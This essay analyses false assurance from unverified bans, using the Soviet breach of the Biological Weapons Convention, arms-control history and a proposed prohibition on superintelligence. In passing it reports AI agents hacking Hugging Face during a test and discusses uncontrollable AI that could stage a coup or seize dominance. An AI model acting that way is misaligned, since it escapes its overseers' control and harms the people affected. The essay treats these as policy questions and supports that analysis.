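# False assurance from unverified bans on dangerous technology

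## What an unverified ban is and how it can mislead

On 10 April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty in which states give up weapons made from bacteria, viruses and toxins. At the end of 1971, the Soviet Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev had approved a massive expansion of the country's programme to make such weapons, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a publication of the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland. The work continued for about twenty years while the government denied it. The treaty gave the other parties no right to send inspectors.

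A treaty of this sort is an unverified ban, meaning that its parties have no agreed and workable way to check that the others obey it. Besides any harm from the cheating itself, governments that keep their word may come to believe that everyone else does too, and so watch less, spend less on defence and be unprepared if the secret work succeeds. The same worry has applied to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, since a public campaign to prohibit it began in October 2025. Governments have not agreed on a way to check that prohibition either.

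### Terms

A ban may take the form of a treaty, a national law or a pledge among firms. Verification means procedures the parties have agreed to in advance that let others judge whether they comply, such as inspections, declarations or monitoring devices. Zanders (2001), in *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*, counted only four disarmament treaties. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons provided for inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines did not.

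Without verification, a state has to judge others' compliance through its own intelligence, such as satellites, intercepts, agents and defectors. Biological weapons are hard to detect this way because much of the equipment also has peaceful uses. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, quotes an American intelligence estimate from 1963, nine years before the treaty. The analysts believed that the Soviet Union was actively researching biological weapons. They had found no mass-production plant, but they warned that existing vaccine plants could produce the agents in quantity.

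A hidden programme is banned work done in secret, either by a party that claims to comply or by a state or group outside the ban. The Soviet programme was the first kind. In 1986 the Soviet ambassador told a conference of the treaty's members that his country had no biological weapons and was not working to develop any. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, was a group outside any treaty. It was also interested in biological agents but never produced a viable one.

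False assurance means being more confident that a ban is being kept than the evidence justifies, and making decisions based on that confidence. As an invented example, suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival wants a secret programme. An honest rival would certainly sign the ban, and a rival intending to cheat would sign nine times in ten, because signing would barely hinder it. Once the rival has signed, the chance that it intends to cheat is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.70), or about 28 per cent, so the signature provides almost no information. If the government now plans as though the chance were 5 per cent, the 23-point difference is false assurance. If inspectors with an even chance of finding any existing programme visit and find nothing, the chance falls from 28 to about 16 per cent, and that much extra confidence is justified.

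The result depends on how readily states that intend to cheat will sign, and Zanders gives a reason to think that some would be keen to. When nearly every state has renounced a weapon, a state that secretly keeps it can expect to be the only one with it, and this advantage grows as the ban becomes more complete.

The second half of the definition, about decisions, matters as much as the first. Ministers may praise a treaty while their armed forces keep buying masks, vaccines and detectors as before, in which case their confidence is misplaced but has not yet harmed them.

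### A breach, an unseen breach and misplaced trust

Discussions of the Soviet case often conflate three things: a party broke the ban, others failed to see the breach, and those others trusted the ban and changed their behaviour as a result. Only the third is false assurance, and it does not follow from the other two. In Iraq, for example, the ban failed to restrain the government but did not give its adversaries false assurance. The UN Security Council forced Iraq to ratify the BWC in 1991, after its eviction from Kuwait, and according to Zanders, Iraq had been in breach of the treaty's core provisions ever since. The Iraqi government also went to great lengths to conceal its programme. But hardly anyone relied on its word. UN inspectors searched for the weapons, and the country endured sanctions and military punishment.

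Proving false assurance therefore requires showing that compliant parties (the states, firms or laboratories that obey a ban) did less to protect themselves than they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done without the ban, which is a large part of why the argument has lasted so long.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids and permits

Parties to the BWC may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, or transfer them to anyone else. They must destroy any stocks they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. The treaty bans everything within its scope that lacks a permitted purpose, rather than listing forbidden agents. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, means the treaty covers even agents that were unknown in 1972. It also makes compliance hard to judge from outside, because the same culture of anthrax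 bacteria is lawful if its owners intend to make a vaccine and unlawful if they intend to make a weapon.

The treaty permits biodefence, which is work on vaccines, detectors, masks and treatments against biological attack. Zanders explains that each state commits itself individually and "under any circumstances", so one party's violation does not release the others, although they may withdraw. A state that stays in the treaty cannot threaten to retaliate with biological weapons, so it must rely for its safety on diplomacy, other weapons or protection against attack. If trust in the treaty led it to neglect protection, it would give up one of the few substitutes for the weapons it had renounced.

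The treaty has no inspections, but it gives the parties some rights on paper. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, sets them out article by article. Article V commits the parties to consult one another about any problem. Article VI lets a party ask the Security Council to investigate an alleged breach, and commits all parties to cooperate if it does. Article VII concerns help for endangered parties, but no organisation exists to arrange it.

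Zanders calls these "rudimentary instruments". Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an investigation, so the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could block any investigation of a complaint against it. Consultation has been fully tried at least once. In late 1996 the Cuban government blamed the United States for an outbreak of an insect pest, which it believed was a deliberate attack. When talks between the two countries did not settle the matter, Cuba used a consultation procedure that the parties had added in 1991. Nobody requested an on-site investigation. The other states weighed written submissions from both governments and reached no definite conclusion in their report of December 1997. Neither side contested that outcome, and Zanders sees some merit in the procedure as a way of managing conflict, but it did little to establish what had happened.

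### How the inspections fell out of the text

Britain started the negotiation. A minister, Fred Mulley, told Parliament in 1969 that he had tabled a draft that would ban the use, production and possession of biological agents of war, as Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* records. Until then diplomats had dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, and the socialist states and many neutral ones opposed separating them. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says the American renunciation of biological weapons on 25 November 1969 made the separation easier for these states to accept. President Nixon had given up the weapons, and promised to destroy the stocks, without waiting for a treaty.

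In March 1971 the Soviet Union ended two years of criticism and presented its own draft, which covered only germ weapons. The Press' *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971) called the change sudden. On 5 August the two superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts in Geneva, and according to UNODA the negotiators finished in under eight weeks. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that the joint text left out the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Without the research ban, the remaining rules were harder to police, because a foreign government that learned of work on a dangerous microbe could not assume that the work was a violation.

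Britain refused to sponsor the joint draft and, within a week, proposed changes together with Canada, according to newspaper headlines collected in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. In November a member of Parliament asked whether the government would try to restore one of the lost provisions at the United Nations. Under that provision, the UN Secretary-General would automatically open a fact-finding investigation whenever a state complained that someone had used biological weapons against it (Hansard, 1971).

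The provision allowed for inquiries into alleged attacks, which is much narrower than the phrase "on-site verification" suggests. A country that built weapons in secret without using them would never have triggered an inquiry. The minister replied that the agreed draft covered "much the same ground" as the British one. So the provision, had it survived, probably would not have put inspectors into Soviet laboratories.

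Western negotiators probably could not have got more, either. Leitenberg judges that the Soviet government was unwilling to consider on-site verification before 1986, so the realistic alternative in 1971 was probably no treaty. Negotiators left chemical weapons for later, and it took some two decades to reach a convention on them, though that one did include inspections. The BWC's lack of verification also seemed to matter little at the time, because many observers had concluded from Nixon's decision that germ weapons were of little military use.

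According to Leitenberg, people in arms control generally thought biological warfare was no longer a concern after the treaty came into force in March 1975, but most of the Soviet institutes that violated it were established after 1972–75. This is evidence that arms-control specialists, at least, believed the ban was working when it was not. It does not show whether defence ministries shared that belief or acted on it.

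### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The second case is a proposed ban on a technology that does not yet exist. No government has enacted it. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

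The Institute had already asked for a six-month halt to AI training in a March 2023 letter, which Silicon Valley did not heed (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025). The new text drew a wider public, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The count on the Statement's page has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed through the campaign group Ekō.

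The Statement does not address verification, nor does it say who would impose the prohibition, whom it would bind, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. These omissions are fair to note, but they are a weak criticism of a thirty-word text whose declared aim was to make opposition to a race for superintelligence common knowledge. Other people have since written detailed draft treaties. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Even so, developers would have to refrain from building superintelligence until the conditions were met, and each would want to know whether the others were refraining.

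They would first need to agree on what to look for. The Statement's preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's American bill of September 2026, sets a much lower threshold. It includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Their summary provides for a federal agency to monitor advanced AI inside the United States. Abroad, it relies on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, with no procedure for checking a foreign programme.

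The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A British bill with a similar aim is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law News. An agreement between states on inspections seems even further off. In the same month, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

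The condition about safety makes alignment research especially important in this case. The BWC is permanent and has no such condition for ending. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, which they do not always do. Aguirre refers to an episode in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. Scientists could hardly reach a consensus that superintelligence is controllable unless somebody had kept studying how to control it. If a prohibition on superintelligence led compliant parties to neglect this research, they would be less prepared for a hidden programme and would also delay the end of the prohibition.

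### Where the positions part

Views on unverified bans fall into roughly three camps. Some hold that such a ban leaves compliant parties worse off than no ban, because a cheat gains a lead while its rivals stand down. Others think it helps anyway. Zanders criticises the BWC but counts its near-universal rule against germ weapons among its greatest strengths, since the rule makes it harder to keep a weapons programme. A middle camp holds that an unverified ban helps if states commit to safeguards (monitoring, defensive research and readiness) and maintain them while they obey the ban.

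Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact. The first is how much the West missed. The American government reported Soviet non-compliance every year from 1984, by Leitenberg's account, and a well-placed defector reached Britain in 1989, so the West was never completely ignorant. The second is whether the treaty caused whatever neglect of defences there was, since the United States had abandoned its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. The third is whether inspection would have cured the false assurance, since inspectors can miss things and a clean visit may reassure people more than it should. The fourth is whether AI would repeat the pattern. That depends on how visible a secret attempt at superintelligence would be, and on whether alignment researchers would keep their funding and their access to advanced systems once the law banned what they were preparing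 for.

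## The case that an unverified ban leaves those who obey it worse off

According to the case against unverified bans, banning a threat on paper gives governments a reason to employ fewer people to guard against it. Suppose two rival states sign a ban on a weapon, and one obeys while the other secretly continues its weapons program. For some years the obedient state's analysts report no sign of a violation. Ministers take this as evidence of compliance, although the analysts had little chance of finding anything. When budgets tighten, the office that watches the rival's laboratories has no findings to justify its funding, and it loses staff to offices that deal with visible threats. Work on vaccines and detectors shrinks for the same reason. The specialists retire, and few young scientists enter the field because the threat officially no longer exists.

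When a report suggests that a treaty partner is breaking the ban, the compliant state has fewer people left who can judge it. Those who believe the report must deliver an unwelcome message, because accusing the partner means admitting that a national policy has failed and perhaps wrecking other negotiations. Officials ask for better evidence, which gives the violator months or years. By the time proof comes, the violator has a working weapon and the compliant state has let its defences run down. On this view, the compliant state would have stayed alert and been safer without the ban.

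Without this neglect, cheating could not make the ban worse than no ban. In a talk published by the Hudson Institute, a speaker told American diplomats that the trouble was "mistaking a weak system for a strong one". He allowed that a government might accept a weak agreement, provided that the people relying on it understood its weakness.

### How much silence is worth

How much the absence of reported violations should reassure ministers depends on how good the monitoring is. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 cases where a state has signed a ban, the state runs a hidden programme. If monitoring catches one programme in ten, it finds 30 and misses 270. Analysts then have nothing to report in 970 cases, the 270 they missed and the 700 in which the state is honest. The chance that a state with no reported violation has a hidden programme is therefore 270 out of 970, or 27.8 per cent, compared with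 30 per cent before any monitoring. If monitoring catches nine in ten, it misses only 30 programmes among 730 cases with nothing to report, and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent.

So a careful reasoner with weak monitoring who finds nothing should lower the estimate by about two points. This is a problem for critics of unverified bans, because it means a lack of verification does not reassure anybody by itself. A government that knows it can detect very little has good reason to stay worried. False assurance arises only if somebody makes a mistake or an institution behaves as though somebody had.

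The simplest mistake is to overrate the monitoring and put the chance of a hidden programme at 4 per cent when the evidence supports 28. A less obvious mistake is to treat each year without a discovery as a separate test. If each year brought an independent one-in-ten chance of discovery, twenty years without one would lower the estimate from 30 to about 5 per cent. But if the programme is inside vaccine plants that look like any others from above, each year's satellite photographs miss it for the same reason, and the estimate should stay near 28.

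Cutting monitoring also reduces the number of programmes discovered, and a minister who does not know the reason may conclude that the world has become safer. If the chance of catching a programme falls from 50 to 10 per cent, discoveries across the 1,000 cases fall from 150 to 30. Governments can neglect their defences even when they judge the risk correctly. Everyone in a finance ministry might accept the figure of 28 per cent and still give the money to a threat in that week's newspapers. This is not strictly false assurance, since nobody is overconfident, but it leaves the same gap in the defences.

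Some critics would put the initial chance of cheating well above 30 per cent. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute that writes on defence, holds that authoritarian states hostile to the West "typically violate arms control restrictions that become inconvenient". Someone who began at 80 per cent would still be at 78 per cent after weak monitoring found nothing. A government that thought this way might refuse to sign a ban, but if it signed, the monitoring would hardly reassure it. The argument therefore works best as a warning about governments that are more trusting than the critics.

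### Iklé: detection is not enough

Better monitoring may not be enough to solve this problem. Much of the debate around 1960 over a proposed nuclear test ban was about how to detect secret tests, which Fred Iklé, an American strategist, thought was only half the problem. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, examined the likelihood that a risk of detection would not deter a violator unless he feared that the consequences would outweigh his gains. Iklé made the point to a wider public in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. However good the inspectors are, Iklé wrote, a state thinking of cheating will go ahead if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

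He then considered the possible reactions to a violation. He expected little from world opinion, because people would soon forget. He thought political and economic sanctions would affect a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. He divided the remaining option, military measures, into two kinds. Restorative measures return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. Punitive measures go further, with new spending and an end to negotiated restraint, so that the violator finishes worse off than if it had never cheated.

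Restorative measures deter badly. Suppose a cheat gains G if it is not caught, and the chance of detection is d. If detection merely returns everyone to the starting point, the cheat can expect to gain (1 − d) × G, which is positive unless detection is certain. Even at a 90 per cent chance of detection, it loses nothing by trying. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If detection also always brings a penalty P, the cheat can expect a net loss once d × P exceeds (1 − d) × G. The penalty must therefore exceed one ninth of the gain at 90 per cent detection, and nine times the gain at 10 per cent.

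The injured state may also fail to respond to a violation it detects. If detection is 90 per cent likely but a response follows only one time in ten, the cheat faces a 9 per cent chance of punishment. That deters slightly less than a 10 per cent chance of detection followed by certain retaliation. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) set out a framework along similar lines, combining the probability of detection with the value the evader places on evading.

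Iklé was writing about agreements with inspection, but his argument makes unverified bans look worse, because under those bans national intelligence has to supply all the evidence. He thought a democracy would act on such evidence only if the public found it "authoritative and impartial", and secret sources seldom meet that standard. Roberts cites "Yellow Rain", the Reagan administration's allegation that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to win support for the charge, and many allies concluded that they could not trust American evidence.

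Deterring violations also requires a state to accept a heavier defence burden and risk a faster arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". A state that has neglected its defences will find it hard to threaten such a response. False assurance and weak enforcement would therefore reinforce each other, and a rival that noticed the neglect would have more reason to cheat.

Opponents of arms control often cite Iklé as though his question had no answer. Roberts finds this ironic because Iklé later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and his article proposed "a program to deter evasion". Iklé was pessimistic about its chances. By 2001, however, the United States had joined more than thirty arms-control measures, many with standing bodies to handle disputes, and the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to shift North Korea's position during the crisis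 over its nuclear programme. Enforcement is difficult, but it has sometimes had an effect.

### Wallop: arms control and American military strength

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming who sat on the intelligence committee, broadened Iklé's worry into a criticism of a whole policy in "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?", published in the journal *Strategic Review* in the summer of 1983. William Clark, the national security adviser, recommended the article to the president as "tough, thought-provoking" in a memorandum. The memorandum, with the article attached, is among the White House papers in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

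Wallop cared about the state of American forces after two decades of arms control, and thought other senators were wasting their time on whether particular Soviet missiles broke the letter of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. He wrote that Congress had delayed or cancelled weapon after weapon, "in part because of hopes for arms control". By his count, the United States had produced one new missile and planned two more, while the Soviet Union had produced four and begun another generation that would probably include six. *The Limits of Arm Control* (Asman, 1983), a Heritage Foundation report from the same summer, similarly concluded that the talks had mainly assured Soviet superiority in key weapons.

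Wallop's best example is about planning more than money. American strategists had assumed since the 1960s that each side would have roughly as many missiles as launchers. In the summer of 1980 they saw Soviet crews practising reloading their silos during war games, a process that took a few days. This implied that the Soviet Union might have many more usable missiles than anyone had counted. A CIA official told the Senate in a briefing that there was no need for concern, because nothing could be fired after the first exchange. Wallop reports that questioning revealed that neither the official nor his agency had worked out what it would take to stop the reloading. If that account is fair, officials kept an assumption linked to the treaties despite evidence against it, which is close to false assurance.

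Wallop also used the difficulties Iklé had identified to explain why democratic leaders keep quiet about violations. Unless the violator confesses, politicians doubt that their evidence will persuade voters, and they have staked their reputations on the agreement. Whoever announces a violation must then propose an expensive remedy. There is never a good time to accuse the other side while talks continue, and each ally treats the others' silence as a reason to stay silent too. Wallop cited Senator Joseph Biden, who had conceded that the Soviet Union was violating the BWC but still said he strongly supported SALT II, the second strategic arms limitation agreement. Wallop called this a contradiction, but a person can believe that a government is cheating on a treaty nobody can check and still want another treaty with it that satellites can partly check.

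Other episodes support the claim that accusing a violator causes problems for the accuser. According to the Hudson Institute talk, inspectors in Germany between the wars reportedly played down evidence of rearmament because their own governments did not want to know, and President Clinton once admitted that sanctions laws gave his officials an incentive to "fudge" intelligence about weapons transfers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* drew a similar lesson from the radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. After the Americans found the radar, they argued intensely about what to do.

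Wallop is less convincing about cause. He does not say which weapons Congress would have bought without the talks, and "in part" could mean a large effect or a small one. Some evidence in his own article counts against him, since the loudest senators in the debate were accusing Moscow of cheating, and SALT II had failed to win ratification because so many Americans opposed it. SALT was also not an unverified ban, because satellites could photograph silos and submarines. He answered that the negotiators had limited what satellites could count, and so had left out warhead accuracy, production and research. This is a serious criticism, but it applies to verification that covers the wrong things, and it would still apply if inspectors did the counting.

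### What happened to American defence spending

If arms control agreements lull countries, those countries should spend less on defence after signing them. *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987), a book commissioned by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, compares common claims of this kind with the history of actual agreements. Sean Lynn-Jones contributed the study of arms control's "lulling and stimulating effects". An agreement might also stimulate military effort, for instance if a president wins support for it by backing new weapons. In its notice of the book, *Foreign Affairs* asked whether agreements had lulled the United States into spending less on defence, and answered, "Not by the book's evidence—quite the contrary."

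The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground shows how a ban could leave those who obey it worse off. Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the chiefs' most serious reservations concerned a "euphoria in the West" that would eventually reduce vigilance. The chiefs recommended safeguards, and the Senate insisted on them. Michael Krepon, an arms-control advocate, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014) that the result was more than 700 underground tests. He regards the recurring warnings about reduced vigilance as false alarms.

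The chiefs had this influence because presidents needed their support. Miller (1984) explains in *Politics over Promise* that Kennedy had wanted to ban all tests but settled for less because he could not win over the chiefs and believed the Senate would not ratify a full ban without their support. Nixon and Henry Kissinger did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, in part because the military seemed likely to demand too much in return for its support. The armed forces used this need for their support to bargain over arms agreements.

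Believers in lulling can reply that spending would have risen even faster without the agreements. Nobody can rule this out, but a claim that is consistent with any rise in the budget is hard to test. A better reply is that total spending is the wrong measure. SALT limited the number of missiles, and the Hudson Institute speaker suggested that this helped push both sides towards putting several warheads on each one. Money moved to whatever the treaty did not limit. A defence budget can grow in this way while the office that watches for a banned weapon declines, and Wallop's story about the silos concerned a blind spot of that sort.

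Those who make this case can also point out that the American evidence comes from nuclear weapons, where large and powerful organisations still had lawful work to defend. The test ban allowed underground testing, so the laboratories and their allies in Congress could ask for more of it. A ban on an entire class of weapon leaves its makers no lawful version to pursue, and the people who remain, who develop masks or vaccines, may have far less political influence. The American record is therefore strong evidence against the general claim that arms agreements make countries less vigilant, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that total bans do so when defensive work has little political support.

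In 1963, the chiefs' fear that the treaty would lull the country helped prevent that from happening. Kissinger, defending SALT before members of Congress, said the question was "whether we can trust ourselves", and he objected to keeping up tension merely to pay for programmes that survival required anyway. Whether a country can keep funding such programmes without tension probably depends on whether somebody has made the spending a condition of the treaty.

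### When neglect outweighs the benefit of a ban

Even if a ban does cause neglect, it may still be worth having, because it may also make an attack less likely. In its simplest form the comparison is that a ban helps if

(chance of a hostile success under the ban × loss when unprepared) < (chance without the ban × loss when prepared).

A hostile success here means that a hidden or open programme produces the weapon and someone uses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a biological attack would kill 100,000 people in an unprepared country and 40,000 in a prepared one. Without a ban, the country prepares and the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, so the expected death toll is 8,000. With a ban, the country stops preparing. If the ban lowers the chance of an attack to 5 per cent, the expected toll falls to 5,000 and the ban has still helped. If it lowers the chance only to 12 per cent,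 the expected toll rises to 12,000 and the country would have been better off without the ban.

Expected deaths are the same in both cases when the chance of an attack under the ban is 8 per cent. Preparation in this example prevents 60 per cent of the deaths, so the ban has to cut the chance of an attack by more than 60 per cent to make up for losing it. In general, a ban that ends all preparation must reduce the chance of an attack by a larger fraction than preparation would have reduced the harm. This may be hard for a total ban to achieve if, as Zanders argued, the weapon becomes more valuable to a cheat once everyone else has given it up.

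However, a country rarely neglects its defences completely. In the harmful case, where the ban lowers the chance of an attack to 12 per cent, the ban is worthwhile if the country keeps enough of its defences to hold the toll of an attack under about 67,000. It could lose up to 44 per cent of the benefit of preparing and still be better off with the ban, so the size of the lulling effect matters as much as its existence. The rule also leaves out some benefits of a ban, such as the money saved and any accidents avoided by not running a weapons programme.

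### The objection applied to superintelligence

When applied to AI, the argument is that after a few quiet years governments would assume every developer had stopped. Alignment researchers would lose funding and access to the most advanced systems, and intelligence agencies would move their few AI specialists to other work. A state or company working in secret would then build the banned technology after the people best able to notice or respond had dispersed.

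Iklé's restorative measures would be especially weak here because they take time. If a secret project needs four years and foreign intelligence discovers it after three, the compliant side has one year left. If its own laboratories need two years to rebuild their teams and catch up, it will lose the race despite having detected the violation. Catching up would also mean restarting the race that the ban was supposed to end, so a government that feared superintelligence from any source might reasonably hesitate.

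Many supporters of a prohibition fear that nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed, and that it could cause human extinction. If the loss is total whether or not anyone has prepared, the two losses in the break-even rule cancel out, and the ban helps whenever it makes the disaster less likely. Preparation then matters only if it lowers that chance, for example because analysts find the secret project in time to stop it, or because alignment researchers have developed methods that even a secret developer would adopt.

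Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent without a ban, 8 per cent with a ban and continued preparation, and 12 per cent with a ban but neglected preparation. Neglect removes a third of the ban's benefit, but the ban is still much better than none. With neglect, it would do harm only if the chance of disaster without it were below 12 per cent. Somebody might well believe that, because they expect leading laboratories to solve the alignment problem if governments let them continue. The disagreement would then be mostly about how dangerous open development is, and only secondarily about whether a ban lulls people into neglect.

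The objection has more force if a secret developer could control what it built and use it to dominate everyone else. The loss would then be very large but perhaps not total, and a prepared rival might limit it. The BWC allows countries to prepare by making vaccines, but the most useful preparation against a secret AI developer might be advanced AI of one's own, and a prohibition could forbid much of that.

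## The case for a ban without verification, and for a ban with safeguards

Supporters of a ban without verification compare it with an open race. If the technology stayed legal, they argue, every capable state or company would work on it with large budgets and the best scientists it could hire. A ban ends that work wherever people obey it, and one hidden programme may be less dangerous than several open ones.

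Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a dangerous technology within ten years. Without a ban, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If four obey a ban and the fifth continues in secret at the same pace, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Anyone who fears the technology in any hands should therefore prefer the ban. But critics mostly fear that a cheat will be the only one to have it. The chance that the fifth developer alone succeeds is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6 per cent, without a ban and 10 per cent with one. The ban reduces this danger only if secrecy cuts the cheat's chance of success by more than about a third.

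### What a cheat has to hide

A government running a banned programme cannot advertise for staff or let them publish, and it has to disguise its purchases. Foreign suppliers may refuse to help. In *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* (1990), Matthew Bunn, then editor of the magazine *Arms Control Today*, pointed out that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria had all relied heavily on outside help to acquire chemical weapons. He expected a convention against those weapons to make them significantly harder for other states to acquire, although he admitted that export controls alone had achieved little.

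Anyone who cheats on a ban also has trouble testing what they build. Bunn wanted to prohibit flight tests of certain missiles because a military that cannot test a missile gradually loses confidence in it. A test ban works well for missiles, which other countries can watch in flight, but much less well for experiments inside a building.

Everyone who works on a hidden programme can expose it, and a ban gives them a reason to, because the work now violates their country's commitment. Suppose the work takes 2,500 person-years, and in any year one participant in a thousand tells a foreign government. The chance that nobody tells is 0.999 to the power of 2,500, or about 8 per cent. That chance is the same for 250 people working ten years as for 500 working five, so a smaller team is no more secret if it takes proportionately longer. But if fear of the police lowers the rate to one in ten thousand,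 the chance that nobody tells rises to 78 per cent. The Soviet Union may have been closer to the lower rate, since the well-placed defector who reached Britain did so in 1989, seventeen years after his government signed the BWC.

A ban also makes a discovery easier to interpret. Bunn proposed prohibiting military exercises in Europe with more than 25,000 troops. The Soviet Union and its allies had used large exercises to cover their preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. He conceded that no agreement could make such a build-up physically impossible, but thought a ban would "raise the political threshold". While large exercises are lawful, a neighbour who sees one has to guess whether it is training. Once they are banned, the neighbour can immediately call it a violation and start preparing. The advantage is smaller under the BWC, because legality there depends on the owner's intent.

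### Bunn: treaties outlast good intentions

Bunn mainly argued that ratified treaties make restraint hard to reverse. In 1963 and 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union took a series of matching steps to limit their forces. By 1990 the only restraint left from that period was the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which had been ratified. President Reagan abandoned the unratified SALT II agreement with moderate political damage, but he could not undo the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

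But these examples only show a treaty restraining an American president, who had to deal with a Senate and a free press. The Soviet Union broke the same treaty with its Krasnoyarsk radar. Treaties may therefore restrain democracies more than their rivals, as critics fear. A supporter can reply that without the treaty the radar would have been lawful, and both countries could have openly built missile defences on any scale.

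Bunn counted detailed verification among the chief benefits of negotiated agreements because it lets a government detect a reversal in time to respond. His essay helps the case for unverified bans only by showing that a treaty can influence governments in ways that do not depend on inspectors.

### Would a state that understood the danger cheat?

The AI version of the argument about costs comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to outlaw both superintelligence and research into more efficient AI algorithms. They argue that if people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, preventing superintelligence would require much more intrusive measures. *Why a research ban?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, estimates that making it illegal to publish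 new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies, leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest, who would have far less money.

They give no data for this figure. Even if it is right, 100 out of 100,000 capable researchers would continue, and by their own account a single paper in 2017 started the development of large language models. But a hundred people in hiding would lack the computers, funding and open discussion that turned that paper into working systems. The bigger gap in the argument is that it only covers people who fear the police, whereas the police would protect scientists in a secret state laboratory.

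Yudkowsky and Soares rely on self-interest to keep governments from cheating. They argue in If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that a state that understood superintelligence would have no reason to cheat, because it would expect its own project to kill its leaders along with everyone else. They concede that a reckless government might try if it believed it had a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. At those odds, a leader who weighed expected gains against expected losses would go ahead unless he thought extinction was at least nineteen times as bad as the prize was good. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real odds are far worse, because nobody is close to being able to control such a system.

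One objection is that governments may disagree about the odds, as Washington and Moscow disagreed in 1971 about whether germ weapons were worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares mention North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them. That restraint supports their claim that leaders avoid suicide, but North Korea still built a forbidden weapon because it thought possessing one was safe.

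If a ban rests on shared fear, the alignment research needed to end it could weaken it while it is still in force. As the research progressed, governments would have more reason to believe that they could control a superintelligence. They would then be more tempted to build one in secret, perhaps well before scientists generally agreed that it was safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first of these objections by proposing a coalition. Major powers that believed their survival was at stake could warn a doubting government that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on informed self-interest alone, since they also call monitoring and enforcement necessary and accept that the coalition might have to use military force. If their claim is correct, fewer states would want to cheat, so the same amount of monitoring could justify more confidence,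 though the coalition would still have to find the few that did.

### ControlAI: ban superintelligence at home, and negotiate the rest

ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, thinks a country should ban it without waiting for others. Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that an uncontrollable system able to stage a coup would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else, so a government that gives up such a system loses nothing it could have used.

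They take a different view of what they call precursors, such as computing power, data centres and current AI systems, which have military, scientific and commercial uses. They regard an American ban on new data centres as unilateral disarmament based on "blind trust". For precursors, they propose international agreements that require strict mutual verification and take effect only once enough countries have joined.

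A national ban of this kind has an advantage that Leahy and Alfour do not mention. A country that acts alone has no treaty with its rivals that could mislead it about what they are doing. Its politicians might still treat the problem as solved, but they could hardly claim that a foreign government had agreed to stop.

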